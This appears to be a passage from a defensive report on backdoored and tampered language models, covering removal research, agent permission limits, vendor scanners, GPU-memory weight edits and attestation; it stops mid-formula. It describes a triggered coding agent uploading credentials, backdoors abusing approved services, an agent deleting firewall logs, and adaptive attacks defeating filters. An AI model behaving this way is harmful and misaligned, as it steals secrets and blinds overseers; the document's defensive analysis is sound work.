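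Small differences in how the attacker trained the model may determine whether its backdoor survives. Huang and colleagues took five persistent backdoors and retrained them on examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defender's first step erased four of the five. A defender can't know which kind of backdoor their model has. The experiments covered only one small model, and the attackers, unlike Zhan and colleagues, had not tried to make their backdoors resistant.

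#### Removing a known backdoor

Finding the trigger makes repair more promising. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's internal activity with and without the trigger to find a direction that represents the backdoor. They then edit the weights so that the edited layers can no longer add anything in that direction.

A simple version of this edit also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, because *b* overlaps with the directions that control refusals. To avoid this, they change each weight matrix *W* to

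*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*<sup>T</sup>*W*) / |*u*|<sup>2</sup>

where *u* is the part of *b* at right angles to the refusal directions. The new matrix produces nothing along *b*, and its output along the refusal directions stays the same. A further correction handles changes that build up from layer to layer. The method reduced the success of code injection backdoors to 0%, with little effect on the model's abilities. It removes only the backdoor the defender has found, though, and the attacker may have planted another.

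| Treatment | Trigger known? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean tasks | No | Success fell from 100% to 7–20% |
| The same, against backdoors built to last | No | 21–74% success remained |
| Planting a second backdoor | No | 56 of 100 originals erased |
| Then unlearning the second backdoor | No | Original below 5% success in 35 of 40 runs |
| Editing the weights | Yes | 0% success for code injection |

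#### Retraining or replacement

The researchers could measure these results because they knew the original triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no comparable test, so the company can't verify the treated model, even if the treatment usually works. Restoring a signed copy takes minutes and doesn't depend on whether the treatment works.

If the company suspects that its own fine-tuned model has been tampered with and has no verified copy, it should repeat the fine-tuning from a verified base model. It must check the training data first, because any poisoned examples would plant the same backdoor again. Training the suspect copy further is a last resort, suitable for a model that will have no access to tools or sensitive data.

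### Limits that work when every check has passed

Some tampering will pass every check, so operators should also limit what a model can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, says never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Many companies will find the second recommendation too strict.

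Software outside the model must enforce these limits. An instruction such as "never contact unknown servers" offers little protection, because a backdoored model may ignore it once the trigger appears.

#### One command, two agents

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent opens a file containing the trigger from Zhan and colleagues' experiment. The model responds with a command to upload the project's credentials to an attacker's server.

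| Control | Agent with broad access | Agent with narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The command runs at once | The agent's software pauses and shows the programmer the command |
| File permissions | The agent can read the credentials file | The agent has a copy of the code without that file, so it has nothing to send |
| Network access | The upload reaches the attacker | The connection fails because the server isn't on the approved list |
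| Credentials | The file contains a cloud key that works for months | Any key the agent holds expires within an hour and opens only a test database |
| Logs | The agent can delete the record | A separate machine keeps the record and raises an alert |

With broad access, the attacker gets a working key, and the programmer may see only a fixed bug. With narrow access, any one of the first three controls stops the theft. If all three fail, the attacker can do less with the key because it expires soon. The log may be the first sign that the model is compromised, though it doesn't stop the command.

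Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate gives an example of why the agent shouldn't control its own records. An insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance also warns against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an approval that should no longer apply.

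#### Attacks that stay within the limits

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, Vaughan's blog post about using open models with Codex CLI, points out that a backdoor can misuse permitted operations. It could send data through an approved service or write a subtly flawed patch that passes the tests. If the approved list includes a public code-hosting site, the agent could upload the credentials to the attacker's account there. The operator would have to restrict the agent to the company's own repositories, not just to the site. A flawed patch needs a careful code review, since none of the controls in the table would stop it.

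Vaughan also notes that Codex CLI, as of August 2026, didn't record which checkpoint produced a session. Users would have to log the checkpoint themselves to trace a suspect model later.

Blocking one command may stop a backdoor that issues only that command, but a backdoor that opens remote access lets a person or another AI look for a way around the block. After the Hugging Face break-in, security chiefs convened by the Cloud Security Alliance concluded that conventional controls are still necessary but not sufficient against an agent that will try any available path.

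### Convenience and speed

Narrow access makes agents slower and more annoying to use. Lists of approved network destinations block legitimate downloads until someone updates them, and short-lived credentials can expire in the middle of a long task. Human approval takes the most time. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and a person spends 15 seconds on each, the reviews take 50 minutes. The agent also sits idle when nobody is there to answer, and a person who has approved 150 harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it.

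It is better to let the agent read and edit its own copy of the code freely, and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that affect outside systems, such as payments, releases and new network connections. If 10 of the 200 commands need approval, the reviews take two and a half minutes. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the joint guidance also calls for human approval of high-impact actions.

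Companies will be tempted to loosen these limits. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The agent's model had not been tampered with, but the same limits would have contained the damage. Because they also help against prompt injection and mistakes, they can be worthwhile even for a company that thinks a backdoor is unlikely.

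## What current products offer and how to compare them

In late 2026, a buyer can choose from many products that scan model files for malicious code, and verify signatures with free software. Very few vendors claim to find backdoors in a model's weights, and even fewer offer products that monitor the weights in GPU memory. Vendors use the same terms for different functions, so it's worth reading the technical documentation to see which files a product opens and what it looks for in them.

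### Signature checks

The free OpenSSF tool is the most direct way to check a signed model. It only reports a mismatch, so the operator has to write a start-up script that stops the model from loading when verification fails.

NVIDIA sells a more complete package called NIM, which puts a model and its serving software into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on different servers. NVIDIA signs each container, lists the software inside it and publishes the key for checking the signature, but customers have to check it themselves. The company says in one place that it signs each model and in another that it provides signatures for "a growing set of models", so buyers should confirm that the model they want is signed.

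NVIDIA also advertises an audit of open models' code and weights. It describes reviewing the code that runs a model and the way the model's files store data, but it doesn't describe searching the weights for trained backdoors.

### File scanners

#### HiddenLayer

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sells a scanner that reads model files in more than a dozen formats, including pickle, PyTorch, ONNX, GGUF and safetensors. Customers can use it online, from the command line or on their own servers. It can also record a model's known-good state and compare later copies against that record, which helps when the developer hasn't signed the model.

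Companies that can't send anything outside can use the offline version of HiddenLayer's scanner. It can scan a model from a local file only if the model is smaller than 2 GB, so customers would have to put the 54 GB model from the earlier example into object storage first. The offline version has no dashboard, so they would read the results in logs.

A model can pass HiddenLayer's scanner even if some files in its directory weren't scanned. According to the company's *Model Scanner Release Notes*, which run to September 2025, the scanner recognises Python scripts, shell scripts and most settings files but doesn't scan them. HiddenLayer later added a check for configuration entries that load code from elsewhere. Python scripts are still a concern because some models run them when they load.

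HiddenLayer's scanner may also miss payloads hidden in GGUF files. The company's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* lists HDF5 and safetensors files under hidden payloads, but not GGUF, the format in which the Mir2k account hid its trojan. Newer versions may cover GGUF. A buyer can check by adding a line of harmless text to the end of a GGUF file and scanning it.

Some customers benefit from the scanner without buying it. Dang, a HiddenLayer vice-president who co-wrote Microsoft's announcement, says Microsoft uses it to scan open models before adding them to Azure AI's curated collection. Models from elsewhere don't get this check automatically.

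#### Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, another scanning specialist, in 2025 and now sells model scanning as part of Prisma AIRS. The company's *Supported Model Formats* lists all the main formats for language models.

Each scan applies a set of rules, and the customer can set each rule to block a model or only warn. Some rules look for code that runs when a model loads or answers a request. Others check the licence, the file format, the storage location and whether Hugging Face has verified the publisher. In an example from Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules*, a GGUF file fails because the customer hasn't approved that format and because its chat template contains an operator that can run code.

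Customers should review the default settings, because the location rule probably rejects very little until someone narrows its list of approved locations. That list initially includes Amazon's and Google's storage services and the root directory of the local disk. None of the listed rules verifies a signature. The publisher rule checks the Hugging Face account, so it wouldn't catch a file that an intruder uploaded through a verified account.

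Palo Alto Networks advertises a response time of less than 200 milliseconds. Reading a 54 GB model that quickly would require 270 GB per second, far more than an ordinary disk can supply. For large models, the result presumably comes from an earlier scan, since the company says it has already scanned more than three million third-party models and other artifacts. This is sensible for public models, but a buyer should time a scan of a private one.

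Even a rule in blocking mode works only if someone requests the scan. A server that loads a model directly from storage will bypass the rule, unless the company has set up its systems to load only models that have recently passed a scan.

#### Cisco, JFrog and NeuralTrust

Cisco AI Defense maps the weaknesses it finds in a company's AI supply chain to standards from MITRE, NIST and OWASP. This mapping helps with an audit, but a buyer still needs to ask which parts of a model the product inspects.

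JFrog's Xray scans models that a company keeps in JFrog's own storage system. JFrog offers malicious-code detection for models stored as Hugging Face packages. If the company stores the same model as generic files, Xray identifies it and adds it to the inventory but doesn't check it for malicious code.

A separate JFrog tool scans models on a developer's own machine before they load. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* labels this tool a beta version. The tool doesn't save results in JFrog's central system, so a security team checking that system wouldn't see that a colleague had ignored a warning.

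NeuralTrust promises more than the others. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a public directory of AI security products, lists a NeuralTrust scanner that detects unsafe code and poisoned models and verifies integrity with cryptographic checks. The one-sentence entry gives no formats, size limits or detection rates.

#### Free scanners

Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, offers a free scanner called ModelAudit. Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* describes a strict mode that treats warnings as failures, so a script can easily use the scanner to block a model. The scanner stops after 300 seconds by default, so a user with a large model should check that it finished. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* also describes a check on the distribution of a model's weights, which could reveal a crude edit but isn't a substitute for a tested backdoor detector.

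Düzgün has released GGUF Radar, which detects suspicious content in GGUF files and can rebuild a clean copy. Rebuilding changes the file's hash, so the user should sign the new copy. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, offers Fickling for pickle files. AIShield's Watchtower scans models and the notebooks where people write training code.

In *The Model Is the Malware*, a poster for the 2026 DEF CON security conference, Ali and Case criticise the scanners on model platforms for relying on fixed blocklists. They propose watching what a model does when it loads, for example whether it starts another program or opens a network connection. This catches malicious code that a scanner doesn't recognise, but the company has to load the model in isolation. Code that waits for a later date may also do nothing during the test.

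### Different meanings of "backdoor"

Several vendors advertise backdoor detection, but "backdoor" may refer to a program hidden in the model file, an extra path in the computation graph, or behaviour trained into ordinary weights. HiddenLayer lists backdoors with ransomware and coin miners in its description of hidden payloads, so there the word refers to malware.

HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks also look for changes to a model's computation graph. HiddenLayer added this check in October 2024, using its own ShadowLogic research. Both companies document the check for ONNX files, which store the graph. HiddenLayer later added detection of control vectors, which steer a model's behaviour and can switch off its refusals.

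Palo Alto Networks says in *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security* that it detects models like the Manchurian Candidate, the brainwashed assassin of the novel and films. The rule it documents looks for a parallel path through the model's architecture, although the comparison suggests a search for trained behaviour. A backdoor like the one Syros and colleagues trained into a coding agent has no parallel path.

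HiddenLayer claims on its current product page, *Secure Every Model You Build, Buy, or Borrow*, that backdoored weights are common in open-source models. The page gives no figures to support this claim or to show how many backdoors the company's scanner finds.

Most of the detectors with published figures are research projects. Microsoft describes its work on extracting triggers as "laying the groundwork for a practical scanner". CrowdStrike published its method for detecting backdoored adapters as research in November 2026. A buyer with skilled staff could try such methods on an important model, but shouldn't pay for a product assuming it includes them.

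### Stealthium and changes in GPU memory

Stealthium, a company that monitors GPUs, comes closest to selling a product that checks a model while it runs. According to SecurityWeek, customers install an agent that reads activity data from the GPUs. The product's sensor links each piece of work sent to the GPU to the Python code that requested it.

In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated the sensor on an attack in Stealthium's own laboratory. They used a small model that could answer a few questions. A malicious Python library edited the model's weights in GPU memory using the method behind PoisonGPT. The model then gave a false answer, although its file on disk hadn't changed.

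Ordinary security software looks for programs that open files, start other programs or contact the network. The edit required none of these actions and looked like the GPU's routine calculations. Stealthium's sensor could trace those calculations to the library that launched them.

Attackers do get malicious libraries onto AI servers. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite an April 2026 attack in which two releases of lightning, a Python package for building models, stole credentials as soon as anyone imported the package. An attacker with the same access could have edited model weights instead.

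Detecting that an unexpected library used the GPU is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the weights changed. Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe detecting weight changes as ongoing research. The sensor was tested against one attack on one small model, which isn't enough to estimate how often it would raise false alarms on a busy server, where legitimate updates regularly change which code uses the GPU.

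Operators who hash weights in memory should take their reference hashes from a separate clean machine. In the demonstration, the library altered the weights after they had loaded, as the program prepared the model to answer questions. If the operator had computed the reference hashes after that, they would have matched the altered weights, and every later check would have passed.

Spoczynski and Melara's method for hashing weights on the GPU is still a research design, so an operator who wants repeated hashing will probably have to build it.

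Eclypsium checks the firmware, hardware and low-level software beneath the model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by Eclypsium and NVIDIA showing how an attack on this layer could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium's product is a reasonable purchase for a company that owns many GPU servers. A company that rents them usually can't inspect the firmware and has to ask the host about it.

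### Confidential computing

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode. Amazon uses its own Nitro hardware, which can sign a report on the software a rented machine started with. The customer can block an altered server by withholding a decryption key, but has to build or buy the software that checks the reports. The customer must also make sure the report covers the weights, because none of these services can guarantee this for every application.

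OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which would allow a model's weights to run only on approved hardware. The public demonstration uses made-up attestation evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Buyers should therefore treat the standard as an early preview.

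### Inventories

An inventory lists the models a company uses and where they run. It lets the company investigate a suspect model faster, but it can't detect a changed file unless it also stores and compares hashes.

The free OWASP AIBOM Generator produces a bill of materials for a model on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer and ModelAudit can produce one during a scan. Wallarm's *Supply Chain* covers AI software that is already running. It can show which agents use a vulnerable package, and it flags weights stored as pickle files for review. A flag means that the format is risky, not that the file is malicious.

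### Products and functions

In the table, "yes" means the seller documents the function, and "claimed" means the seller gives few details and no detection rates. "Research" covers experiments and early demonstrations. A dash means the cited material doesn't describe the function.

| Product or service | Signature or hash check | File scan | Backdoor detection | GPU memory | Attestation | Inventory | Response to a failed check |
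|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing (free) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Reports; a script can block |
| NVIDIA NIM and confidential GPUs | Yes | NVIDIA reviews code | – | – | Yes | Software in the container | Customer must act |
| HiddenLayer Model Scanner | Claimed | Yes | Graphs, control vectors | – | – | Yes | Reports; a script can block |
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | – | Yes | Graphs | – | – | Scan records | Blocks or warns |
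| NeuralTrust Model Scanner | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | – | – | – | Ask the seller |
| Cisco AI Defense | – | Claimed | – | – | – | – | Ask the seller |
| JFrog Xray | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Approval policies |
| ModelAudit (free) | – | Yes | Weight statistics | – | – | Yes | Reports; a script can block |
| GGUF Radar (free) | – | GGUF only | – | – | – | – | Reports; can rebuild the file |
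| Microsoft | – | Curated Azure models | Research | – | Yes | – | Customer can withhold a key |
| Google Cloud, Amazon | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Customer can withhold a key |
| CrowdStrike | – | – | Research, adapters only | – | – | – | – |
| Stealthium | – | – | – | Yes for GPU activity; research for weight changes | – | – | Ask the seller |
| OPAQUE Weight Custody Manifest | – | – | – | – | Research | – | Designed to block |
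| Wallarm Supply Chain | – | Marks pickle files | – | – | – | Yes | Reports |

Eclypsium isn't in the table because it checks the machine, not the model. No independent organisation appears to have tested the commercial products on a shared set of tampered models, so buyers have to rely on the sellers' descriptions and their own trials.

### A count of OWASP's directory

OWASP's directory gives a rough idea of how many products check the model. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced an expanded version that groups products under generative AI security, agent security and red teaming (attacking a system to test it). The table covers the first 21 entries as of late 2026, with each entry counted once under the main function in its description.

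| Main function | Entries |
|---|---|
| Checks model files | 3 |
| Inspects or controls prompts, responses or other live interactions | 5 |
| Tests a model or application with simulated attacks | 4 |
| Monitors or governs the use of AI | 4 |
| Broad platform | 2 |
| Other, such as access requests or data preparation | 3 |

The directory has 21 entries but only 19 products, because it lists a NeuralTrust firewall and a ForceAI monitoring product twice each. Three products check model files: Watchtower, NeuralTrust's scanner and SentraScan, which also examines the tools and documents connected to a model. Four inspect live interactions. Only the NeuralTrust scanner's entry mentions cryptographic checks, and no entry mentions attestation or the weights in GPU memory.

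An older and longer list, OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, gives a more lopsided result. In May 2026 it had about 69 distinct entries, but only 12 had tags for specific functions. Eleven of those 12 had at least one tag for inspecting prompts or responses, such as "LLM Guardrails" or "Adversarial Input Detection". Four had a tag for model signing, supply chain verification or bills of materials, and of those four, only CalypsoAI's platform had the signing tag.

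Neither count measures the market. The 21 entries are a small sample, and OWASP says the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026) draws on suggestions from companies and the community, so companies that want publicity are more likely to appear. HiddenLayer is missing from the May list.

The tags are also very broad. CalypsoAI's platform has more than 30, including digital model signing, but its description in the newer directory mentions only testing, defending and monitoring AI. Fickling has no function tags, even though it checks model files. The directory can help a buyer find products, but a tag isn't evidence that a product performs that function.

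### Questions for a seller

A short written answer to each of these questions should reveal most of the gaps described above:

1. Which files does the product open, and how does it report a file it can't read?
2. Does "backdoor" mean malware, a changed graph or trained behaviour?
3. What does the product compare our model with, and who can change that reference?
4. Does it run at download, at every load or continuously?
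5. Does the model still load if the product fails, times out or loses its connection?
6. What is the largest model you have tested, and how long did it take?
7. What are the detection and false alarm rates, and who chose the test models?
8. Do our weights, or anything computed from them, leave our network?
9. Could an administrator of our server switch the product off without anyone noticing?

The fifth answer often involves a compromise. If a model can't load without the scanner, an outage at the seller can stop the buyer's service. If it can load without the scanner, an attacker may be able to get a bad model through by causing a timeout. One solution is to keep running models that have already passed and block only new ones until the scanner is working again.

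The buyer should follow up on the seventh question by asking for a separate detection rate for each kind of tampering and for the number of clean models in the false alarm test. A 99% detection rate on malicious pickle files does not measure how well a product detects backdoors in weights.

### A trial with harmless changes

A buyer can test most of these products without a real backdoor by making four harmless changes to a copy of a model on a test server with no customer data.

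One test is to change one byte in a weights file. The byte should be in the middle, because damage to the header could stop the model from loading for an unrelated reason. Changing one weight slightly should have no visible effect on the answers, but any correct hash check will fail.

The engineer can **change the chat template** by adding a comment, which the server ignores when it builds the prompt. This tests whether the product checks every file or only the weights.

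**Load an unsigned adapter.** A LoRA adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If every number in *B* is zero, *BA* is zero and the adapter has no effect. New adapters normally start this way, so the engineer can create one without training it. The server should still refuse to load it because nobody has approved it.

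One way to test a product is to change one weight after the model has loaded. The change has to be large enough to survive rounding. In bfloat16, the next number above 0.5 is 0.50390625, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5, and the product has nothing to detect. The engineer should read the value back to confirm the change, and restore the original value after the test.

The table shows what products should do when they work correctly, assuming that the signed manifest lists everything the server may load, and that the GPU check covers only the base model's weights and compares them with a clean reference.

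| Change | Hash of the weights files | Signed manifest | Malicious-code scanner | Repeated hashing in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte in a weights file | Alarm | Alarm | Pass | Alarm |
| Comment in the chat template | Pass | Alarm | Pass | Pass |
| Unsigned adapter | Pass | Alarm | Pass | Pass |
| One weight after loading | Pass | Pass | Pass | Alarm |

A malicious-code scanner should pass all four, because none of them contains malicious code. To test a scanner, the engineer can use a pickle file that creates an empty text file when loaded. The trial can't test a backdoor detector either, so the seller should supply results on models that an outside researcher prepared, including models with triggers the seller didn't know.

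Clean models belong in the trial too. If a product raises no false alarms on *n* clean models, the buyer can be 95% confident that its true false alarm rate is below

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

A scanner that raises no false alarms in a test of 30 models could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 10%, which could mean a lot of wasted work at a company that scans hundreds of models a month. Testing 300 models without a false alarm would lower that limit to about 1%.

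The trial should also include one authorised update, such as a new model version, which staff should be able to approve without switching off the check. For every alarm, the engineer should record how long it took, who received it, whether they read it, and whether the model kept answering requests in the meantime.

### Minimum sets for three buyers

#### An API customer

A company that uses a model through another company's API has no model files to scan, so it doesn't need a model scanner for that model. The safeguards it does need don't require a specialist product. They are a private set of test prompts, a list of the applications that use the model, and a contract that names the exact model version. If the model can use tools, the company's own software should also limit what those tools can do.

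An attested service is worth paying for if the customer can't accept the host's word, for example because the model makes medical or financial decisions.

#### A company running an open-weight model

Here the company needs at least a manifest that covers every file, a check against it at each load, and a script that blocks the model from starting if a file doesn't match. If the developer signs its models, the company should verify that signature first. If the developer doesn't, the company can sign the first copy it receives. It should accept only safetensors weights where possible, scan the remaining files with a free tool, and have someone read the chat template. An agent also needs the narrow permissions described in the previous section.

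All the software for this is free, so the main cost is staff time. A commercial scanner is worth buying when many teams download many models, because it can apply the same rules everywhere and keep the records in one place. GPU monitoring is a lower priority unless the company shares GPUs with other customers or lets agents run their own code on them.

#### A developer of its own models

A developer needs everything on the previous list and also has to protect the process that produces the model. The developer should sign each checkpoint as soon as training ends, using either a key kept in secure hardware or a short-lived certificate, and record the data and code used to produce it. The person who changes a model shouldn't be able to approve its release alone.

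Unlike its customers, the developer can also keep clean checkpoints from every stage of training. If it later suspects an edit, it can compare the model's weights directly with a checkpoint instead of relying on a backdoor detector. The stored checkpoints need separate access controls, so an intruder can't alter both the suspect model and the clean copy.

A developer that hosts its model for others should also hash the weights in memory repeatedly. It should add attestation next if the servers belong to someone else or if customers want evidence of which version they are using. The research detectors can provide extra evidence before a major release, but a clean result shouldn't replace any of the other checks.

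## Why more products filter inputs than check models

The shortage of model checks is mainly in tools that find trained backdoors and tools that confirm which weights a machine is running. OWASP's newer directory lists three products that check model files, almost as many as the four that inspect live prompts and responses.

Both filters and file scanners outnumber these scarcer tools, and each gap needs explaining. The gap with file scanners helps rule out explanations, because a reason that would discourage file scanners as much as backdoor detectors can't explain why only the scanners are common.

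### Where the money went

Large security companies have bought many AI security start-ups since 2024. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight deals made within 18 months.

| Company bought | Buyer | Price | Purpose, according to Forrester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Launch Prisma AIRS |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million (estimate) | Model validation |
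| Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300–350 million | Governance of AI use |
| Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million | Guardrails for models and agents |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | Detection and response for AI |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million | Monitoring of AI use |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | Defences around a running model |
| Apex Security | Tenable | About $105 million | Risk management |

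Zscaler's purchase of SPLX isn't on the list. PrivSource's *CrowdStrike to Acquire Pangea to Secure Enterprise AI* describes SPLX as offering an inventory of AI systems, automated attack tests and runtime guardrails.

Acquisition prices don't support the idea that investors saw no value in checking models. The two largest deals, for Protect AI and Robust Intelligence, totaled about $1.15 billion, and both companies were known for examining models. Lakera, Pangea, Prompt Security and CalypsoAI, which work mainly on prompts, responses and the use of AI, sold for a total of about $990 million. The comparison is imprecise because Protect AI and Robust Intelligence also sold filters.

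These deals are also weak evidence of what customers need. Forrester thinks the buyers wanted skilled staff and, above all, didn't want to be the only major vendor without an AI product. Companies also buy what they lack: when CrowdStrike announced the Pangea deal, it said that its own products already protected AI models and that Pangea would add security for prompts, responses and messages between agents. Some of the prices are estimates, and SentinelOne paid partly in its own stock.

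Sales figures have a similar problem. Palo Alto Networks said in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Prisma AIRS had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within a year of its general release. The suite includes model scanning and prompt filtering, so the total doesn't show which one customers are paying for.

Some of the demand for filters comes from concern about employees rather than attackers. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025) describes Pangea as a tool for monitoring how employees use outside AI services. A company worried about staff pasting customer records into a chatbot has a reason to buy such a product even if the company is never attacked. Backdoor detectors have no similar everyday use beyond defending against attacks.

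### Buyers without weights

A company that calls a model through an API has no model files to scan, and most companies seem to be in this position. A mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures (2025) found that 13% of companies' AI workloads used open-source models, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so it isn't neutral. A later Menlo report estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on finished applications. Someone who buys an AI note-taking service, for example, usually gets no access to the model inside it.

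The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) says three providers account for about 88% of US companies' production use of AI through APIs. The figure leaves out companies that run their own models, so it doesn't show how many there are.

Open-weight models have since become much more popular. The table shows their share of traffic through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects applications to many models. The December and August figures come from Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026). The others come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and its next monthly report.

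| Month | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | – |
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August 2026 | 56% | – |

This growth does little to weaken the explanation, because a customer can use an open-weight model without holding its weights. For the June shares, Vercel counted only four labs that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. A company that switches from Claude to DeepSeek through the gateway still sends its prompts to someone else's server.

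Lack of access to model weights is therefore a good explanation for why filters are popular. It doesn't explain why there are fewer backdoor detectors than file scanners, since both need the same files and would have the same customers.

### Attacks that leave a record

Prompt attacks are easy to attempt and to see. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks to language model applications ranks prompt injection first, the supply chain third, and data and model poisoning fourth. A filter also gives security managers a number to report, such as 4,000 blocked prompts last month, while a hash check that works perfectly may go years without raising an alert.

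The number of blocked prompts makes a filter look more effective than it is, because it includes harmless prompts that the filter misjudged and attacks that the model would have refused anyway. But the buyer can cite that number when the contract comes up for renewal.

There is much less public evidence of tampering with weights. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Banerjee and Aarne disagree, citing a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. By their account, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. This is a reasonable example of poisoned training data, but it is unlikely to persuade companies to buy backdoor detectors, because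 the attacker was a researcher and the harm was a jailbreak, which people achieve in many other ways.

*Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) reports growing interest from attackers, but it describes a race to find and patch security holes, a problem that ordinary software security already covers.

Companies may mostly sell defenses against attacks that people have already seen. People have found malicious files on model hubs, and companies sell scanners for them. But no one has publicly reported finding a criminal's backdoor in the weights of a production model, and few companies sell detectors for such backdoors. This explanation is partly circular, because a company without a detector is unlikely to find a backdoor and will then conclude that it doesn't need a detector.

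### What filters do well

The best filters work well against the attacks they are built for. In 2025, Anthropic tested a pair of classifiers that screen prompts and responses for help with dangerous weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. A later version reduced the added cost to about 1%.

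Filters perform much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including commercial and open filters. They tailored their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero. A filter still stops low-effort attacks, which are probably the majority, and makes other attacks slower and more expensive.

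Filtering doesn't establish a model's integrity, because a filter examines text rather than the model. A prompt filter can miss a trigger that looks innocent or an instruction that an altered chat template adds after the filter has run. It would also return the same result for a given prompt whether the model was genuine or had been tampered with.

Filters that also read responses and tool calls catch more. They might flag a cloud key in an outgoing message or a command that downloads a script from an unknown server. They would be detecting the effect of the tampering, so the operator would still need the other checks to find out whether the cause was an altered model or an injected instruction. They would probably miss a flawed patch or biased advice, which look like ordinary output.

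Many filters are AI models, so attackers can tamper with them too. Lelle's poisoned adapter was one such filter. A company that runs its own filter should hash and sign the filter's files, as it does for the main model.

### Installing a check

A filter is easy to add because it handles only text. The same product can sit in front of Claude, DeepSeek or a company's own model, and the customer doesn't have to know how the model works. Check Point says Lakera's product screens inputs, outputs and data from outside documents and tools, in more than 100 languages. A seller can develop a filter once and offer it to almost every company that uses AI.

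To build a product that hashes weights in GPU memory, a vendor would need to know where each serving program puts them, how it splits them between GPUs and how it handles every compression format. An update to the serving software could change any of these. Attestation requires particular processors, a list of approved measurements and someone to maintain the list. Both approaches take substantial engineering work for a small number of customers.

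File scanning is much easier because the main file formats are public and change slowly. This convincingly explains the shortage of runtime checks, but not the shortage of backdoor detectors, many of which could accept an uploaded model just as a scanner does.

Checks during training are harder still, because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing a snapshot of each step but admit that this would probably create a storage bottleneck. For the 54 GB model from the earlier example, snapshots of 100,000 steps would take up 5.4 petabytes, not counting the training data or optimiser state. Banerjee and Aarne also say that many security measures slow developers down so much that companies don't adopt them.

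### Free tools

Software for signing models is free, NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, and the big cloud companies include attestation in the price of machines that support it. A new company would therefore find it hard to charge for these checks. Companies can check signatures without buying a dedicated product, so counting products makes integrity protection look scarcer than it is.

Companies can sometimes sell tools even when free ones exist. ModelAudit and Fickling scan model files for free, but HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks still sell scanners. Their customers pay for central rules, records, support and a vendor they can hold accountable. A company could sell the same services for model signatures, for example by managing keys and blocking unsigned models across thousands of servers.

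This explanation also can't account for the lack of backdoor detection products. No free tool detects backdoors reliably, so a company selling a good detector would face little competition.

### Proving that a detector works

Backdoor detectors are hard to sell because a bad one looks much like a good one. Both report that nearly every model is clean, which is nearly always correct because few models have backdoors, and nobody finds out when the bad detector misses one.

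The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market in 1970, using the example of used cars. Suppose a good detector is worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costs the seller $70,000 to provide, while a bad one is worth $10,000 and costs $5,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value. If a fraction *q* of the detectors on sale are good, that is

$10,000 + $90,000 × *q*

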